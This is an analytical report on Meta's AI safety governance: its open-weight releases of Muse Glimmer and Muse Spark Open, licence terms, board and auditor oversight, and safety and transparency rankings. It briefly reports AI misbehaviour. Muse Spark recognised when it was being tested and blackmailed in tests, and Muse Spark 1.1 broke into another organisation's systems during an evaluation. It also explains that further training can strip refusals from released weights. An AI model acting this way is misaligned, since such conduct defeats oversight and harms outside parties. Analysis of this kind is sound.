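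The lawyer example works because both sides use the same tool at the same time, in front of a judge. The hacking example works if defenders can repair flaws about as quickly as attackers find them. Neither is much like a biological attack, as Dwarkesh Patel had pointed out to Zuckerberg in 2024.

Zuckerberg treated biology separately this time. He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He thought governments should approve new treatments faster and control the physical materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling knowledge. He wrote that Meta and others should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge.

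Controlling materials is a good idea whatever Meta does with its models, but waiting for harmful examples is much harder to defend. The first example might kill a great many people, and a company can't adjust much once it has published the weights. Zuckerberg treated the lack of precedents as a reason not to assume the worst, while Meta's own safety team had treated the same uncertainty as a reason to rate Muse Spark high-risk. Three days before Zuckerberg's essay, Blunt Rochester had written that the country "cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before setting federal standards for testing and containing models.

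Most of the argument is also about access to models rather than their weights. A free app could give everyone a superintelligent lawyer without the weights being published. Publishing them does let people use a model privately and keep using it after its developer changes its mind. Zuckerberg's best example was Hugging Face, which had relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. But these benefits are smaller than the balance of power he described, and a developer would have to weigh them against the danger of the particular model.

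### Would a month's delay matter?

Zuckerberg also warned that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership while foreign models race ahead. He wrote that companies copy each other's innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable.

He proposed that companies provide the government with unfinished versions of new models during training, and with engineers who could help repair critical systems, instead of going through a fixed review period before release. This would give defenders a head start without delaying the public release. He also conceded that if American companies got more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks might be safer.

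Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by roughly one point a month, which is less than the margin of error on many models' scores. A delay before release also needn't delay research, because a company can train its next model while somebody examines the last one. And if rivals copy quickly, an early release gives them something to copy, especially if it includes the weights. Zuckerberg defended distillation, the practice of training models on other models' output, so he presumably accepts that Chinese developers will get some of the benefit of an American open release.

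Meta's own schedule doesn't suggest that a month is critical either. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 in August and published the weights in October, after giving the model more safety training. Zuckerberg might fairly answer that Americans could use the closed version in the meantime, but people who needed an open one had to wait.

He claims in the essay that the United States falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a bigger national security problem than any specific issue in AI's development. He was writing about the country, not Meta, but according to the corner-cutting prediction, a developer that has fallen behind reasons the same way, and the company he headed was behind.

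### Muse Glimmer

In the same essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's board would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, and that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". He explained the gap by saying that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now up and running. He didn't mention biological risk, which Alexandr Wang had given as a reason for keeping the original Muse Spark closed. Both explanations could be true, because a new lab may have had nothing else ready to share. But if danger had been the main obstacle, it is strange that Zuckerberg didn't explain how Meta had overcome it.

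Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, alter and sell the model for any purpose as long as they keep the required notices. All the Llama models had come with Meta's own, more restrictive terms. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists Glimmer's intended uses, including writing code, reading screenshots and documents, and generating synthetic data, which are artificial examples for training or testing other models.

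*Optime 30B*, by the Hugging Face user arpecious, reproduces Meta's model card for Glimmer, which describes it as "distilled from Muse Spark". This means Meta trained Glimmer to imitate Muse Spark, a larger model. Meta had rated Muse Spark high-risk for biology before safeguards, and a distilled model can learn dangerous knowledge from the model it imitates. But a model with 30 billion parameters can hold much less of that knowledge, and Meta could choose which of Muse Spark's answers Glimmer learned from.

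The April framework's exemption for smaller, weaker models is reasonable for a model like Glimmer, but it does not justify releasing Muse Spark Open, which is 27 times larger and came from the same line of models that Meta had twice rated high-risk.

### Muse Spark Open and its licence

Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time and can take in a million tokens. Meta put the weights on Hugging Face and on the services of three cloud companies. Several other firms run the model on their own computers and sell access to it.

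By the time the weights appeared, Muse Spark 1.3 and the two Muse Wonder models had overtaken Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta kept all three closed. Kitson reports that Wang explained that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to offer good open alternatives.

A company that wanted to protect its revenue would choose this schedule, but a cautious company might also do so to see how people misused a model while it could still withdraw the model.

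Meta held back less than the version numbers suggest, though. Meta's engineers wrote in the PyTorch announcement that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3. Most of a model's knowledge is in its base model, so people who download Muse Spark Open miss the later training that made 1.3 better but probably get most of its knowledge of biology and computer security.

Kitson contrasts Meta's closed flagship with Zuckerberg's recent podcast remarks that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. This is a little unfair, because Muse Wonder is not secret, and anyone can pay to use it. The flagship contrasts more sharply with Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, in which he argued for publishing weights.

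Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open, and Lambert summarises its terms. Many developers can use the model for free, but a company that makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta before deploying it in products. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must follow an acceptable use policy. All these conditions also apply to altered versions of the model and to its output. Companies may use the model for internal research and applications.

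The limit comes to $240 million a year, which many medium-sized companies exceed. Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a handful of very large companies. The rule on output is also a step back from Llama 3.1, whose licence let developers train other models on its output. Lambert thinks the new terms leave it unclear whether developers can safely do so with Muse Spark Open.

Lambert explains that other open-model developers set revenue limits to get a share of the income when companies resell access, which is probably Meta's purpose too. Like the Llama 2 licence, this one mostly protects Meta's business, and only the acceptable use policy is about harm. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He says almost nobody complied when Meta required a similar label for Llama.

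The licence terms may also matter in Europe. Kitson describes the release as taking advantage of the EU's AI Act, which exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks. Glimmer's Apache licence gives it a good claim to the exemption. Muse Spark Open's claim looks weak because its licence restricts who may use it commercially and for what purposes. It would also lose the exemption, whatever its licence, if European regulators decided that it posed a systemic risk.

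Wang told reporters that he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and that he would welcome foreign developers adopting its core principles. Meta was embarrassed in 2024 when researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted a Llama model. Wang's position is more realistic, because Meta can't keep a downloadable model out of any country, but it also means accepting that some of those developers will use the model in ways Meta dislikes.

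### What replaces the guardrails?

Meta used several layers of protection to bring Muse Spark 1.1 from "high risk" to "moderate or lower", but most of them disappear when somebody downloads the weights. Companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open can filter and monitor their customers, and in the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta recommends adding guardrails suited to each use. Responsible companies may well follow that advice, but an attacker won't.

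Meta used more safety training instead. Its engineers wrote that this made the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails", and called it a top open-source choice for safety. Meta reported strong safeguards in every category of risk it measured. This improvement matters because many people who misuse a model will just download it and ask, and some of them will give up if it refuses.

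Further training can also remove a model's refusals, as researchers had shown with Llama 2. On the day Meta published Muse Spark Open, PyTorch announced that TorchTitan, a free training tool, already supported the model. Developers can use it for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model from example answers, and for reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good ones. Companies use these methods to teach models to refuse some requests, and other people can use them to reverse that training. Meta was right to support the tools, since adapting a model is a major reason to have its weights, and people would have built similar tools anyway. But given that support, Meta can't reasonably treat retraining as an unusual threat.

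The model's size gives some protection, because retraining 816 billion parameters takes much more computing power and skill than retraining Llama 2 did. A beginner with two desktop computers probably couldn't manage it. But only one competent group has to succeed, because it can then post the altered weights for everyone else to download.

Meta's April rules addressed this by calling for tests of a further-trained version before an open release. Meta wrote that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under the renamed framework. If that framework kept the rule, Meta should have tested a further-trained version of the model, and that version should have passed. Meta mentions neither the test nor its result in the announcement.

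Any retrained version that passed probably still had the relevant knowledge. Without refusals, the original Muse Spark had given potentially useful answers on most of Meta's 44 steps towards chemical and biological attacks. Muse Spark 1.1 scored higher than the original on most of the biology tests, including the one on human pathogens, where the score rose from 55.7 to 61.9. Researchers have methods for removing knowledge of a subject from a model, but Meta's announcement described only extra safety training, which normally changes which requests a model refuses more than the knowledge it contains.

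A more plausible justification is that the release added little danger. People could already download a model that did about as well as the original Muse Spark on the 44 steps, and Chinese models that were stronger overall than Muse Spark Open. One more model would give an attacker little extra help, particularly one that refuses more often until somebody retrains it.

This argument is reasonable and may be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the April framework, which no longer treats a rival's dangerous model as an excuse. The framework still allows Meta to compare its model with others when judging the remaining risk. If Meta did so, it should explain this, because customers and governments will otherwise assume that the model met a fixed safety standard, when Meta had only found it no worse than what was already available.

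### The report that followed the weights

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, and its evaluation report on the model has the same date. For Muse Spark Open, Meta released the weights first and promised to publish the full report later. The April framework allows for this delay because it uses the word "promptly".

Meta should still have published the report before the weights. If a critic had found a mistake in the July report, Meta could have tightened its filters or suspended the API that afternoon, but it can't recall Muse Spark Open. Meta had already waited about two months between launching the closed model and publishing the weights, and waiting a few more weeks for the report would have done it little harm.

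The most important result to look for in the model card and the report is how well the model performs on the 44 steps after someone has trained away its refusals. Even a 99 per cent refusal rate for the version Meta published wouldn't show this.

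## Who at Meta decides whether a model is released?

Under the rules Meta published in April 2026, Alexandr Wang decides whether a model is released. Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and also runs the lab that builds the Muse models. Meta's previous framework left the decision to "a leadership team" without naming its members. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg promised to give the board of directors a role, and in December Meta agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. The board or the auditor could become a real check on Wang, but there is no public sign yet that the directors have reviewed a release.

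### From an unnamed team to two named officials

In 2023 the final decision seems to have been Zuckerberg's. The New York Times reported that Meta's legal and policy teams warned him that January about the dangers of an open model, and Meta released Llama 2 openly six months later anyway. Those teams apparently couldn't stop a release. The red teamers had some influence over timing. Meta held back one size of Llama 2 because the red teamers hadn't had time to test it properly.

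The 2025 framework described a process but didn't identify who was in charge of it. The "leadership team" it mentioned could have been a few senior engineers eager to launch, or a committee with lawyers and security staff who cared little whether Llama beat its rivals. The table compares the governance provisions in the two versions.

| Step | Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Meta, version 2 (April 2026) |
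|---|---|---|
| Rating the danger before safeguards | "Senior-level decision-makers" approve the finding on uplift | Chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk |
| Reviewing the risk that remains | Research or product teams, with other specialists "as needed" | The same |
| Approving the release | "A leadership team" | Chief AI officer "or" the director in one passage, the chief AI officer in another |
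| Checks from elsewhere in Meta | General AI governance process | Company-wide review before launch, and periodic reviews by an internal governance team |
| Board of directors | No stated role | General oversight of product and regulatory compliance |
| Whistleblowing | No provision | Existing company policy, with a special protocol in development |

Naming two officials was an improvement, because everyone knows who was responsible if a release goes badly. But Meta is unclear about how they share the power. Under one passage, either of them can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Another passage requires approval from Wang, the chief AI officer, and says the director works under him. The most natural reading is that the director runs the process and Wang makes the final decision.

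Both officials assign the risk rating, so the director could refuse to agree to a low one. But the director would be refusing their own boss, and Meta doesn't explain what happens if the two disagree. The approval rules don't require the director's consent to a release that Wang wants.

### Wang's conflict of interest

Meta hired Wang to produce competitive models, so a delay hurts him immediately and visibly, while the harm from releasing a dangerous model is uncertain and would fall mostly on strangers.

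This matters even if Wang is honest, because so many of these decisions are judgement calls. In April, somebody had to decide whether Muse Spark's tendency to recognise tests was a reason to delay it, and how much blackmail and similar behaviour in tests was acceptable. An honest person who badly wants to launch will tend to settle such doubts in favour of launching.

The lab's staff also help write the case for release. Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1 lists the lab's own preparedness, red teaming and alignment team among its authors. After describing the safeguards, the report concludes that "we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1".

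Some evidence suggests that the conflict hasn't corrupted the ratings. Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 high-risk for hacking before safeguards, when it could have defended a lower rating. But only a high rating after safeguards prevents a release, and in its reports on Muse Spark, Contemplating mode and Muse Spark 1.1, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Those ratings may all be correct, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check because Meta keeps many details of its safeguards secret.

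It makes sense to give Wang responsibility for safety work, because he can change how the lab trains a model, which a separate safety office might struggle to do. The framework also obliges him to give the director enough money, staff and computing power for state-of-the-art risk work. He could do both without having the final say on release.

Meta says it follows a "Lines of Defense" model of risk management. In the usual version, which is common in banking, the first line is the business unit that takes the risk, the second is a separate risk department, and the third is internal audit. Bank regulators expect the second line to be independent of the first. By that standard, a director who reports to Wang is in the first line.

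### Internal review and whistleblowing

Two of Meta's internal checks come from outside Wang's lab. The first is a mandatory risk review, which covers new launches across the company and verifies that safeguards are in place. It could catch a filter that nobody had switched on. It is less clear whether the reviewers could overrule Wang about a filter that works badly, since Meta's framework doesn't give them that power.

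The second is the internal governance team, which periodically reviews how Meta manages risk. These reviews are useful for finding bad habits, but Meta doesn't promise one before each release, so the team might find a serious mistake only after Meta has published a model's weights.

Meta's plans for whistleblowers are fairly good as written. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework, or a substantial danger to the public, confidentially or anonymously. Meta will update them on its response, and it promises not to punish people who report a breach in good faith or refuse to do something unlawful.

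The weakness is that all reports eventually reach the internal governance team, the chief AI officer, Wang, and the director of alignment and risk. Suppose an engineer believes that Wang approved a model despite a failed test. Her complaint would go to Wang, to the director who works for him, and to the governance team, which doesn't. Anonymity would help her only if many people knew about the test, because otherwise Wang could guess who had complained. Letting employees report directly to the board's independent directors would solve most of this problem. Meta was also still developing the protocol when it released Muse Spark, so employees who had doubts about that launch had to rely on the company's general policy.

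Meta's approval rules mostly concern deployment, but a model can do damage before then. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, broke into another organisation's systems during an evaluation. The published rules don't name anyone who must approve a risky test in advance, though Wang oversees the "entire evaluation and mitigation process". Senator Blunt Rochester's office asked Meta whether the teams behind the test had followed its approval and risk-assessment procedures, and whether it had held anyone accountable if they hadn't. The office also asked how Meta had changed its governance as a result.

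### The Virtue AI hires

Approval rules work only if someone has the skill and standing to object. In late June 2026, Meta hired specialists from Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. Virtue AI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on AI security for the US government's standards institute. About three months later, Meta dismissed staff it had hired from Virtue AI, according to a Semafor story summarised in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026).

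These people worked specifically on AI safety, not on general reviews of Meta's products. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the arrangement hadn't gone as planned and blamed a clash of working styles. He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and risk management.

Nothing in the report suggests that the staff had tried to stop a release, and new teams often fail for ordinary reasons. Still, Meta lost experienced people at a busy time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) announced the company's most capable models to date on 12 October, ten days after Semafor's story, and Muse Spark Open followed three days later. Whatever the reason for the episode, it can't have encouraged the remaining safety staff to raise objections.

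### What the board can do in a company Zuckerberg controls

In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that it was in nobody's interest "for me or anyone else to be a sole decision-maker" on deploying superintelligence. Meta was therefore giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. He encouraged other AI companies to do the same and thought an industry-wide version would be useful.

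The power to approve the criteria may be the more valuable of the two. In April, Meta published new criteria on the same day as the first model it had judged by them. If the directors have to approve the criteria beforehand, Wang's team can't quietly relax a criterion after seeing a bad result.

The directors' power to review releases is harder to assess because Zuckerberg didn't say whether they would review a model before its release, or what would happen if they found that it failed. Suppose a model misses one of the approved criteria a week before launch. If Meta needs the directors' agreement to release it, Wang has to fix the model or persuade them to change the criterion. If they only review releases afterwards, he can launch the model and explain himself at the next meeting. A review after release would be almost useless as a safeguard for an open-weight model.

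Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, largely because his shares carry ten votes each and most other people's carry one. Someone who held all the ten-vote shares would need only a little over 9 per cent of the company to outvote everyone else. Because shareholders elect the directors, Zuckerberg can replace them, while the directors have no practical way to remove him.

He acknowledged in the essay that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", but pointed out that the chief executives of all the leading AI companies have extensive authority over releases. That is true, but a chief executive whose board can fire him has to take its objections more seriously. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes him as being "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people discuss, and by that reasoning he should want directors he can't easily remove.

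The board could still affect whether a model is released. Removing a director for blocking a dangerous model would be slow and embarrassing, and a director who resigned in protest would attract a lot of attention. The directors would be most useful if Wang wanted to rush a release and Zuckerberg had no strong opinion, and least useful if Zuckerberg wanted to rush it himself.

Directors also need their own source of information. They work part-time, and few could find the weak point in a safety report of more than 150 pages. If all their evidence comes from Wang's lab, they will probably approve whatever the lab recommends.

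Meta has released several models since the essay appeared on 10 August, but it doesn't appear to have published any criteria that it says the board approved, or the result of any review by the directors. The directors may have done this work in private, and the framework that Meta had renamed by October could be what they approved. Meta could easily confirm this by stating when the directors reviewed each model and what they concluded.

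Meta has accepted binding outside decisions about posts. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals, can order the company to restore or remove a post, and it publishes its reasons. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open letter to AI developers, and its title is good advice for Meta. The Oversight Board's power over Facebook posts is clearer than the power Zuckerberg described for Meta's directors over models.

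### The White House accord

For much of 2026 Meta was also slower than its rivals to let the government examine its models. In June it was the only major US developer that hadn't agreed to submit its AI for federal review, and the Trump administration was pressing it to do so, according to a New York Times story cited in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). By August Zuckerberg himself was proposing early government access.

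On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and both an internal team and an independent outsider should check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

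The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, lists the main ones. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" for the board committee to meet and review its compliance.

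The accord could fill the biggest gap in Zuckerberg's August promise, because the directors on the committee would hear from an auditor as well as from Wang. Meta has used outside testers, including Apollo Research and Irregular, but they examined particular models for particular dangers. An auditor would examine whether Meta's whole system of controls works, and that could include the test environments that failed in the Muse Spark 1.1 incident.

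The commitments are also weak because they are voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release several models before the first audit is complete. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, also don't give the auditor the power to stop a release.

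Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Until then, if Meta misses a deadline or ignores its auditor, the main penalty will be bad publicity, which depends on outsiders finding out.

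## Does distance from the frontier explain Meta's record, or does something else?

Meta was about 12 points behind the frontier both when it released Llama 2 and when it released Llama 4. Distance from the frontier therefore can't explain why researchers ranked it first among ten AI developers for transparency in 2023 but ninth among thirteen in 2025.

Other explanations account for particular decisions better than distance from the frontier does. New laws explain much of what Meta wrote into its 2026 framework, and its business interests fit its choices about access fairly well. The growing power of its models and its change of leadership probably mattered too, but their effects are hard to separate because so much changed at Meta in the same year.

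### Meta's grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has independent experts grade AI companies on safety. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents, news reports and the companies' survey answers. Reviewers graded the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is 4 points and an F is 0.

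The table adds results from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Edition | Meta | Meta's rank | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | F (0.65) | 6th of 6 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) |
| July 2025 | D (1.06) | 5th of 7 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) |
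| December 2025 | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| July 2026 | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta gained 0.41 points between the first two editions, but most of that gain reflected an industry-wide improvement. Anthropic gained 0.51, xAI 0.48 and OpenAI 0.78.

Meta rose to fourth in 2026 because its own score improved by 0.22 points. The scores of the other seven companies in both editions all fell, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's fell very little. Meta would have ranked fourth even if xAI and Z.ai, the two companies it overtook, had kept their old scores.

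A gain of 0.22 is less than the step from a D to a D+, and the method changed slightly between the two editions. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to its "current harms" area. Meta's grade fell only in that area, from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against the company over children's safety. The new indicators therefore don't explain Meta's improvement, and may have made it look smaller.

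Meta did better on risk assessment, governance, safety frameworks and information sharing. The reviewers praised the threat modelling in its April framework but complained that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds. That complaint is only partly fair, since Meta had published example pass marks for several tests. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grade reflects the launch of Muse Spark but not the break-in by Muse Spark 1.1 or the return to open weights.

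The index also reflects the institute's policy views, so a careful company could lose marks for disagreeing with them. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

The index is perhaps most useful for showing which of Meta's lapses other companies shared. Meta dropped its promise to stop developing a dangerous model, but *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that several of the largest developers had weakened key commitments. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. All four also reversed earlier bans on military use. The reviewers found that no company had run an uplift trial with people on the flagship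 model they assessed, so Meta was not unusual in having none for Muse Spark.

Being behind can't explain changes that the leading companies also made. Competition might still explain them, because some of those companies made their pledges depend on what their rivals do.

### Meta's scores for transparency

Researchers from Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its flagship model. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta ranked highest in the first edition with an "unimpressive" 54. The table combines that result with figures from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), some of which are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

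| Edition | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Average of all companies | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 54 | 48 | 36 | 40 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 60 | 49 | 51 | 47 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 31 | 35 | 46 | 41 | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

The raw scores are not comparable from year to year. In 2023 the researchers collected the information themselves, while in 2024 companies submitted reports and could disclose unpublished information. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the test, keeping only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adding 55 new ones, and making several others stricter.

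Meta's transparency score fell further from 2024 to 2025 than those of other companies that faced the same changes. Meta lost 29 points, while OpenAI lost 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that Writer and IBM raised their scores significantly on the harder test. So the industry became less open, or the test became harder, but most of Meta's fall seems to have been specific to Meta.

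Meta had an advantage in 2025, too, because it prepared its own report. Companies that did so scored about twice as high on average as those that left the work to the researchers. Anthropic did not prepare its own report but still scored 15 points higher than Meta.

Some of the losses are easy to trace. Meta's Llama 2 paper listed the kinds of harmful request the model should handle carefully, and Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4. Meta also stopped describing the stages of training and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data. It scored one point on the five indicators about risks and none on the five about safeguards, while OpenAI and Anthropic each scored three on risks and four on safeguards.

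This index measures disclosure, so a company could test its models well, say little about it and score badly. It also covers matters that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as water use. Meta's score in the 2025 edition is based on Llama 4, so it can't show whether the long reports on the Muse models have made up for Meta's earlier lack of disclosure.

### Do other companies that trail score worse?

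If falling behind makes companies careless, other companies that trail should also get poor marks, and they do on the safety index. In July 2026, the three companies at the front all scored above 2, and none of the other six scored above 1.32.

This is probably the best evidence that distance matters, but the two groups differ in other ways. Three of the six are Chinese companies that work under different rules and publish fewer voluntary commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had people working on AI safety long before it was clear who would lead, so they may be careful for reasons unrelated to their lead.

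xAI is a better comparison for Meta, because it is also American and in August 2026 the two companies tied on Artificial Analysis's index, where xAI appears as SpaceXAI. Yet xAI's safety grade had fallen from 1.17 to 0.65 between December and July, while Meta's rose. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The grades rest on evidence from before June, so the timing doesn't match exactly, but two companies at a similar distance from the frontier evidently can behave very differently.

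The transparency index shows the opposite pattern from the safety index. Its top three companies in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which builds models near the frontier. They sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. A company that trails can therefore be very open if its customers reward openness.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each of the four other explanations is useful only if it predicts something that distance from the frontier doesn't. The table gives one such prediction for each explanation and the decisions that best test it.

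| Explanation | Prediction | Best test |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules and reports change when laws take effect, whatever the gap | The framework of April 2026 |
| Capability | A stronger model gets more testing, even at the same gap | Llama 2 compared with Llama 4 |
| Business | Meta keeps private what it can sell | Muse Wonder compared with Muse Spark Open |
| Leadership | Practice changes when the managers do, and not before | Llama 4, then the first year under Alexandr Wang |

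### Law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Meta published the second version of its framework in April 2026, and it has a lot in common with the law.

| SB 53 requires large developers to | Meta's April 2026 framework |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Review "at least annually" |
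| Publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model | Report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally | Summaries to "relevant authorities", as appropriate |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Reporting of critical incidents, as appropriate |
| Let staff report dangers anonymously and keep them informed | The same, in a protocol still in development |

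Meta and the California statute also both use 10^26 training operations as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that, so Meta seems to have had California in mind. Meta also promises a channel for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which is almost exactly the phrase in the statute, and lists "evolving regulatory requirements" among its reasons for publishing extra reports.

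The timing also supports the explanation that the law caused the change. Meta's gap with the leader was at its widest just before it published the new framework. If being behind made Meta cut corners, it should have loosened its rules then, but it tightened most of them. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Companies at very different distances from the frontier did the same thing at about the same time, as one would expect if the law was the cause.

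But SB 53 mostly requires companies to write rules, publish them and follow them. It doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or stop anyone from releasing weights, so it can't explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed, or why it stopped treating a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for its own. Meta also promised to publish a "model spec" describing how its models should behave, including that they should accept being shut down, and to test models against it. SB 53 requires neither. Meta's first framework came out seven months before SB 53 passed and followed from a voluntary pledge, so the law can't explain that either.

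In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral all signed. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose obligations for these models took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

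Distance from the frontier alone doesn't explain Meta's refusal to sign the code, since Mistral also trailed the frontier and signed. The refusal fits better with a company that resists safety procedures unless they are compulsory. Kaplan's objections may also have been reasonable, since a company can dislike a code without being careless.

If Meta's controls improve in 2027, outsiders won't easily know whether Meta wanted to improve them or was complying with the law. Illinois, for example, has added a requirement for independent audits in SB 315.

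### Capability

A model that can't help anyone build a weapon needs little protection. If this explains Meta's record, Meta should become more cautious as its models become more capable, whether or not rivals' models are ahead. A model's distance from the frontier is a poor guide to its capability. Llama 4 Maverick was far behind the frontier in April 2025, but it scored almost seven points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4 had when GPT-4 led the field.

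Llama 2 and Llama 4 were about equally far behind the frontier, but Llama 4 scored 19 points higher, so comparing them is a good way to separate the effect of capability from that of distance. If capability drove Meta's caution, Meta should have tested Llama 4 much more. It may have done so in private, but it published far less about its tests of Llama 4. Llama 3.1 is also hard to explain by capability, because it was slightly weaker than Llama 4 and Meta published two uplift studies of it.

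The explanation fits Muse Spark better. It scored nearly 20 points more than Maverick, and Meta tested it at length and kept the weights private. Perhaps caution jumps when a model crosses some threshold, rather than rising steadily with capability. Meta's framework works this way, as would any sensible policy. Llama 4 could then have fallen just below the threshold.

But six months later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a stronger model than the original Muse Spark. If the threshold explained why Meta withheld the first model, Meta should have withheld the second too, unless the extra safety training could survive retraining, which Meta didn't show in its announcement. Capability therefore explains how much testing Meta did in 2026 better than it explains who got the weights.

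### Business

Giving models away cost Meta little in 2023 because it earned its money from advertising. As its AI spending grew, it had more reason to charge for its models, and in July 2026 it made its API generally available to developers. If the business explanation is right, Meta will keep its best product private once it has something to sell, and give away models that contribute less to revenue.

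Meta launched Muse Wonder as a closed model on 12 October 2026 and published Muse Spark Open three days later. Its managers, the laws it operated under and its distance from the frontier did not change in between. The main commercial difference was that Muse Wonder was Meta's best product, while newer models had already overtaken Muse Spark 1.2. The revenue limit in Muse Spark Open's licence also fits a commercial explanation.

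Constantin reported in September that Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but hadn't decided whether to publish those of 1.3. A cautious company might also open a weaker model and keep its strongest closed, but these two share a base model, so the decision should usually be the same for both if danger is the only consideration. Meta may have been waiting for test results, but it may also have been waiting to see how well 1.3 sold.

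The business explanation doesn't easily account for Muse Spark, which Meta released as a closed model in April 2026 but was hardly selling. A company may keep a model closed because it hopes to charge for it later, but that reasoning could explain almost any closed release, so it does little to test the business explanation.

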